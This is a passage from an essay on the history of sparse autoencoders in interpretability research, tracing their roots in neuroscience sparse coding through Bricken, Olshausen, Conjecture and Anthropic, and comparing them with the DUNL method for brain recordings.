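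Bricken and Cengiz Pehlevan compared sparse distributed memory with attention, the operation by which a transformer gathers information from other tokens. In sparse distributed memory, the number of neurons that the query and a stored pattern both reach falls almost exponentially as the two move apart. Attention weights also fall exponentially as a token's match with the query gets worse, so the two operations are approximately the same under certain conditions. The paper began as a project for a class that Pehlevan taught and appeared in 2021. Bricken had therefore worked on overlapping storage and the noise it causes before *Toy Models of Superposition*, but sparse distributed memory overlaps whole memories, not features of the current input.

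Another chapter, written with Olshausen, Rylan Schaeffer and Gabriel Kreiman, is much closer to SAEs. They trained networks with a single wide hidden layer, typically of 10,000 units, to reconstruct images after adding random noise. They used no L1 penalty, but the hidden activity still became sparse. A ReLU unit whose input is well below zero still outputs zero when a little noise is added, so it passes none of the noise on. Training therefore gives the units negative biases and makes each respond only to patterns strong enough to stand out from the noise. With enough noise, many of the units came to resemble simple cells in V1.

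Bricken and coauthors concluded that the brain may use sparse codes mainly because of noise, with the energy saving as an added benefit. The mechanism closely resembles one in the toy models, where a negative constant removes small amounts of interference from other features. This interference takes the place of the random noise in Bricken's networks.

In an appendix to their December 2022 report on the first SAE experiments, the researchers at Conjecture cited Bricken's result and tested it on their artificial activation vectors. Networks trained with noise also recovered the known features, though usually very slightly less accurately than those trained with an L1 penalty. The range of suitable noise levels was narrower than that of suitable penalties. The researchers had hoped that adding a little noise would make the right L1 penalty easier to find, but it made hardly any difference,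 so they left it out.

The final research chapter of Bricken's thesis is *Towards Monosemanticity*. Bricken, who first implemented SAEs at Anthropic, introduces it by writing that the team's way of decoding superposition "builds directly" on sparse coding research into how the brain represents images. He had some reason to emphasise this continuity in 2025, because a doctoral thesis needs a common thread and his was sparsity. But he had also written a paper with Olshausen, and his coauthor Adly Templeton had probably written a thesis on sparse coding of word vectors, so it would be surprising if neither had drawn on what they knew.

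Bricken's interest in AI came before his training in neuroscience and helped lead him to it. He writes that Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a book about the dangers of advanced AI, first sparked his interest in neuroscience, AI and the foundations of intelligence when he was at school. His neuroscience training may have shaped his approach to interpretability.

### Did safety researchers import compressed sensing?

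Greenspan, Berman and colleagues give a simpler account of this history in *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026). They write that AI safety researchers "imported" compressed sensing and its "workhorse", dictionary learning, from applied mathematics. The toy models then made the superposition hypothesis testable, and SAEs made it useful on real models. Greenspan and colleagues attribute the success to quick movement between theory and experiment, a clear purpose and a willingness to adapt ideas from another field.

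Some of this fits the documents well. Elhage and colleagues took a design decision and a lower bound from compressed sensing, and their paper prompted the Conjecture experiments within three months.

However, "imported" suggests that the work started with compressed sensing. The superposition hypothesis grew out of the study of individual neurons, and Elhage and colleagues consulted Indyk about results they already had. The account also misstates the origin of dictionary learning, which came from Olshausen and Field's work on vision. Greenspan and colleagues' case study omits neuroscience, so it misses the most direct route by which sparse coding reached Anthropic. Nobody had to import the ideas in Bricken's case, because he brought them with him when he changed fields.

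Greenspan and colleagues also slightly understate the gap when they write that SAEs entered mainstream interpretability less than a year after the toy models. The toy models appeared in mid-September 2022 and *Towards Monosemanticity* in October 2023, nearly thirteen months later.

Greenspan and colleagues tell this story because they want to repeat its success. Several of them work at institutes of theoretical physics, and they propose to adapt renormalisation, a framework physicists use to describe a system at a larger scale by averaging out its fine detail. They plan to build a "toy model of renormalisation" and then a general tool, modelled on the toy models of superposition and on SAEs. Their plan gains a useful precedent if earlier researchers succeeded by bringing in mathematics from outside, which may explain why they simplify the history.

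Researchers' training also affects how they describe a problem. A larger SAE can split a latent for scientists into separate latents for Einstein, Turing and Goeppert-Mayer. Leask and colleagues take such splitting as evidence that SAEs don't find indivisible units. Greenspan and colleagues compare it to a physical system that reveals more detail at a finer resolution. They expect a feature to look different at different scales, and see the task as finding the scale that suits the model.

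### Scale and engineering as a rival explanation

Another possibility is that training mattered little, and that SAEs appeared when they did because companies had language models worth examining and enough computing power to do it. The best evidence for this view is that knowing the method was not enough for Olshausen's own circle to produce *Towards Monosemanticity*. Yun and colleagues, a group that included Olshausen and had few equals in sparse coding, applied dictionary learning to a transformer in 2021. But they wanted to visualise what a model represents, and they used far less data than Anthropic did two years later.

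The aim of finding every feature came from AI safety. Elhage and colleagues hoped for "enumerative safety", which means listing all of a model's features and checking that none leads to dangerous behaviour. They credit Elhage with recognising the idea's importance and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, with developing it further. Finding every feature requires a method that works on a very large scale, and a neuroscientist studying vision has no comparable reason to attempt it.

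The contribution statement for *Towards Monosemanticity*, which Bricken reprints in the thesis, also supports this explanation. It credits Templeton, Bricken and Tom Conerly with the engineering that let the team train on so many tokens. The other authors add that it is hard to convey how much work Bricken and Templeton put into adjusting the algorithms and their settings. Much of the work was making a simple method run reliably on a lot of data.

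The teams at Anthropic and around Lee Sharkey arrived at the same method at about the same time, but they were not independent, so the timing is not strong evidence that the idea was already circulating among researchers. Their contact began well before Bricken commented on the Conjecture report. Bricken names Beren Millidge, later one of the report's three authors, as a supervisor of a project in autumn 2020. The project concerned Karl Friston's free energy principle, so the two had discussed a theory of how the brain works before they worked on SAEs.

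In a comment added after both teams had published, Sharkey guessed that the Conjecture report had brought progress forward by between 0.1 and 4 months. If so, someone else would soon have done the same work, as Merton's account of multiple discovery would predict. Sharkey also thought the two teams' results partly vindicated Conjecture's policy of publishing quick, rough work, a policy unrelated to the researchers' training.

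The researchers' surprise is another clue to what they had learned. The Conjecture team and a couple of other researchers had doubted that such a simple autoencoder would recover the true features. Yet the team also cited a textbook by John Wright and Yi Ma with a proof that L1 minimisation can recover such features.

Similarly, one commenter on the report had thought an L1 penalty was exactly right for sparse reconstruction until Sharkey mentioned shrinkage. A statistician who knew the lasso would have expected shrinkage, so the exchange suggests that at least some people following this work had not learned about sparsity from statistics.

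The researchers' training probably helps to explain which theorems they cited, whom they consulted and which methods they tried. The available models and computing power probably better explain why the results came in 2023 rather than when Yun and colleagues first examined the inside of a transformer.

### What a few biographies cannot show

*Toy Models of Superposition* has 16 authors and *Towards Monosemanticity* has 25. Bricken wrote about his education at length, but most of the others did not. The contribution statements list who did which task but not what anyone had studied. For example, they credit Olah with suggesting the toy model but don't explain what led him to it. The Conjecture report and the paper by Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues also describe experiments but not the researchers' education. An account based on the people who left the most detailed records will tend to exaggerate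 the importance of their training.

There is also no comparison group. Many people studied sparse coding and never worked on language models, and some who worked on SAEs may have learned the subject in a few weeks from a textbook, such as the one by Michael Elad that Elhage and colleagues recommend. Testing whether training changes how people frame a problem would require comparing researchers with different backgrounds who faced the same problem without talking to one another, but these researchers read one another's drafts.

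### Sparse autoencoders and brain recordings

Bricken also expects SAEs to work on brain recordings, because the conditions that favour superposition probably exist in the brain too. Neuroscientists have long discussed a similar idea called population coding, in which many neurons together represent something that none of them represents alone.

Demba Ba (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability*, describes one such method, DUNL (deconvolutional unrolled neural learning), which Ba and colleagues published in the journal *Neuron*. Single neurons in the brain often respond to several things at once. For example, a dopamine neuron's response to an event can reflect both how valuable the event is and how much it stands out. Researchers often average many repetitions of an experiment to get a clear signal, but this hides how the response varies between repetitions.

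DUNL treats a neuron's activity over time as a sum of a few standard responses, called kernels, each of which can occur at different times and strengths. Suppose a kernel has the values 1, 2 and 1 over three time steps. If it starts at step 10 with a strength of 3 and again at step 12 with a strength of 1, the neuron's activity from step 10 onwards is 3, 6, 4, 2, 1. The sparse code is zero everywhere except for a 3 at step 10 and a 1 at step 12. The method has to find both the kernels and the code, so it is a form of dictionary learning in which the atoms are kernels that can shift in time.

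Ba and colleagues found the code by turning the steps of an optimisation algorithm into the layers of a network, as Gregor and LeCun had done with LISTA. They used DUNL to separate the two parts of the dopamine response, to detect events from the activity of neurons in the thalamus during whisker stimulation, and to distinguish between responses to pulses of odour.

DUNL grew out of several years of research at Harvard, and Ba writes that SAEs became popular for language models only after this work. DUNL therefore seems to have developed from the same older methods as SAEs, but separately from interpretability research. Interpretability may still have contributed some of the vocabulary, since Ba describes biological neurons as "polysemantic" and as encoding concepts "in superposition", while also using the neuroscientists' term, "mixed selectivity".

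The people involved have since brought the two lines of work together. Ba sat on Bricken's thesis committee and coauthored both *Projecting Assumptions*, which tested what shapes of concept an SAE can isolate, and *From Flat to Hierarchical*, which built an SAE from matching pursuit.

Ba also notes that in both fields, a person usually has to look at the components and decide what they mean, which leaves open whether they are the true ones. Ba suggests studying brains and AI systems while they solve puzzles or play games. The rules of a game limit the number of ways to play it well, so researchers would have fewer possible algorithms to choose between when explaining the activity.
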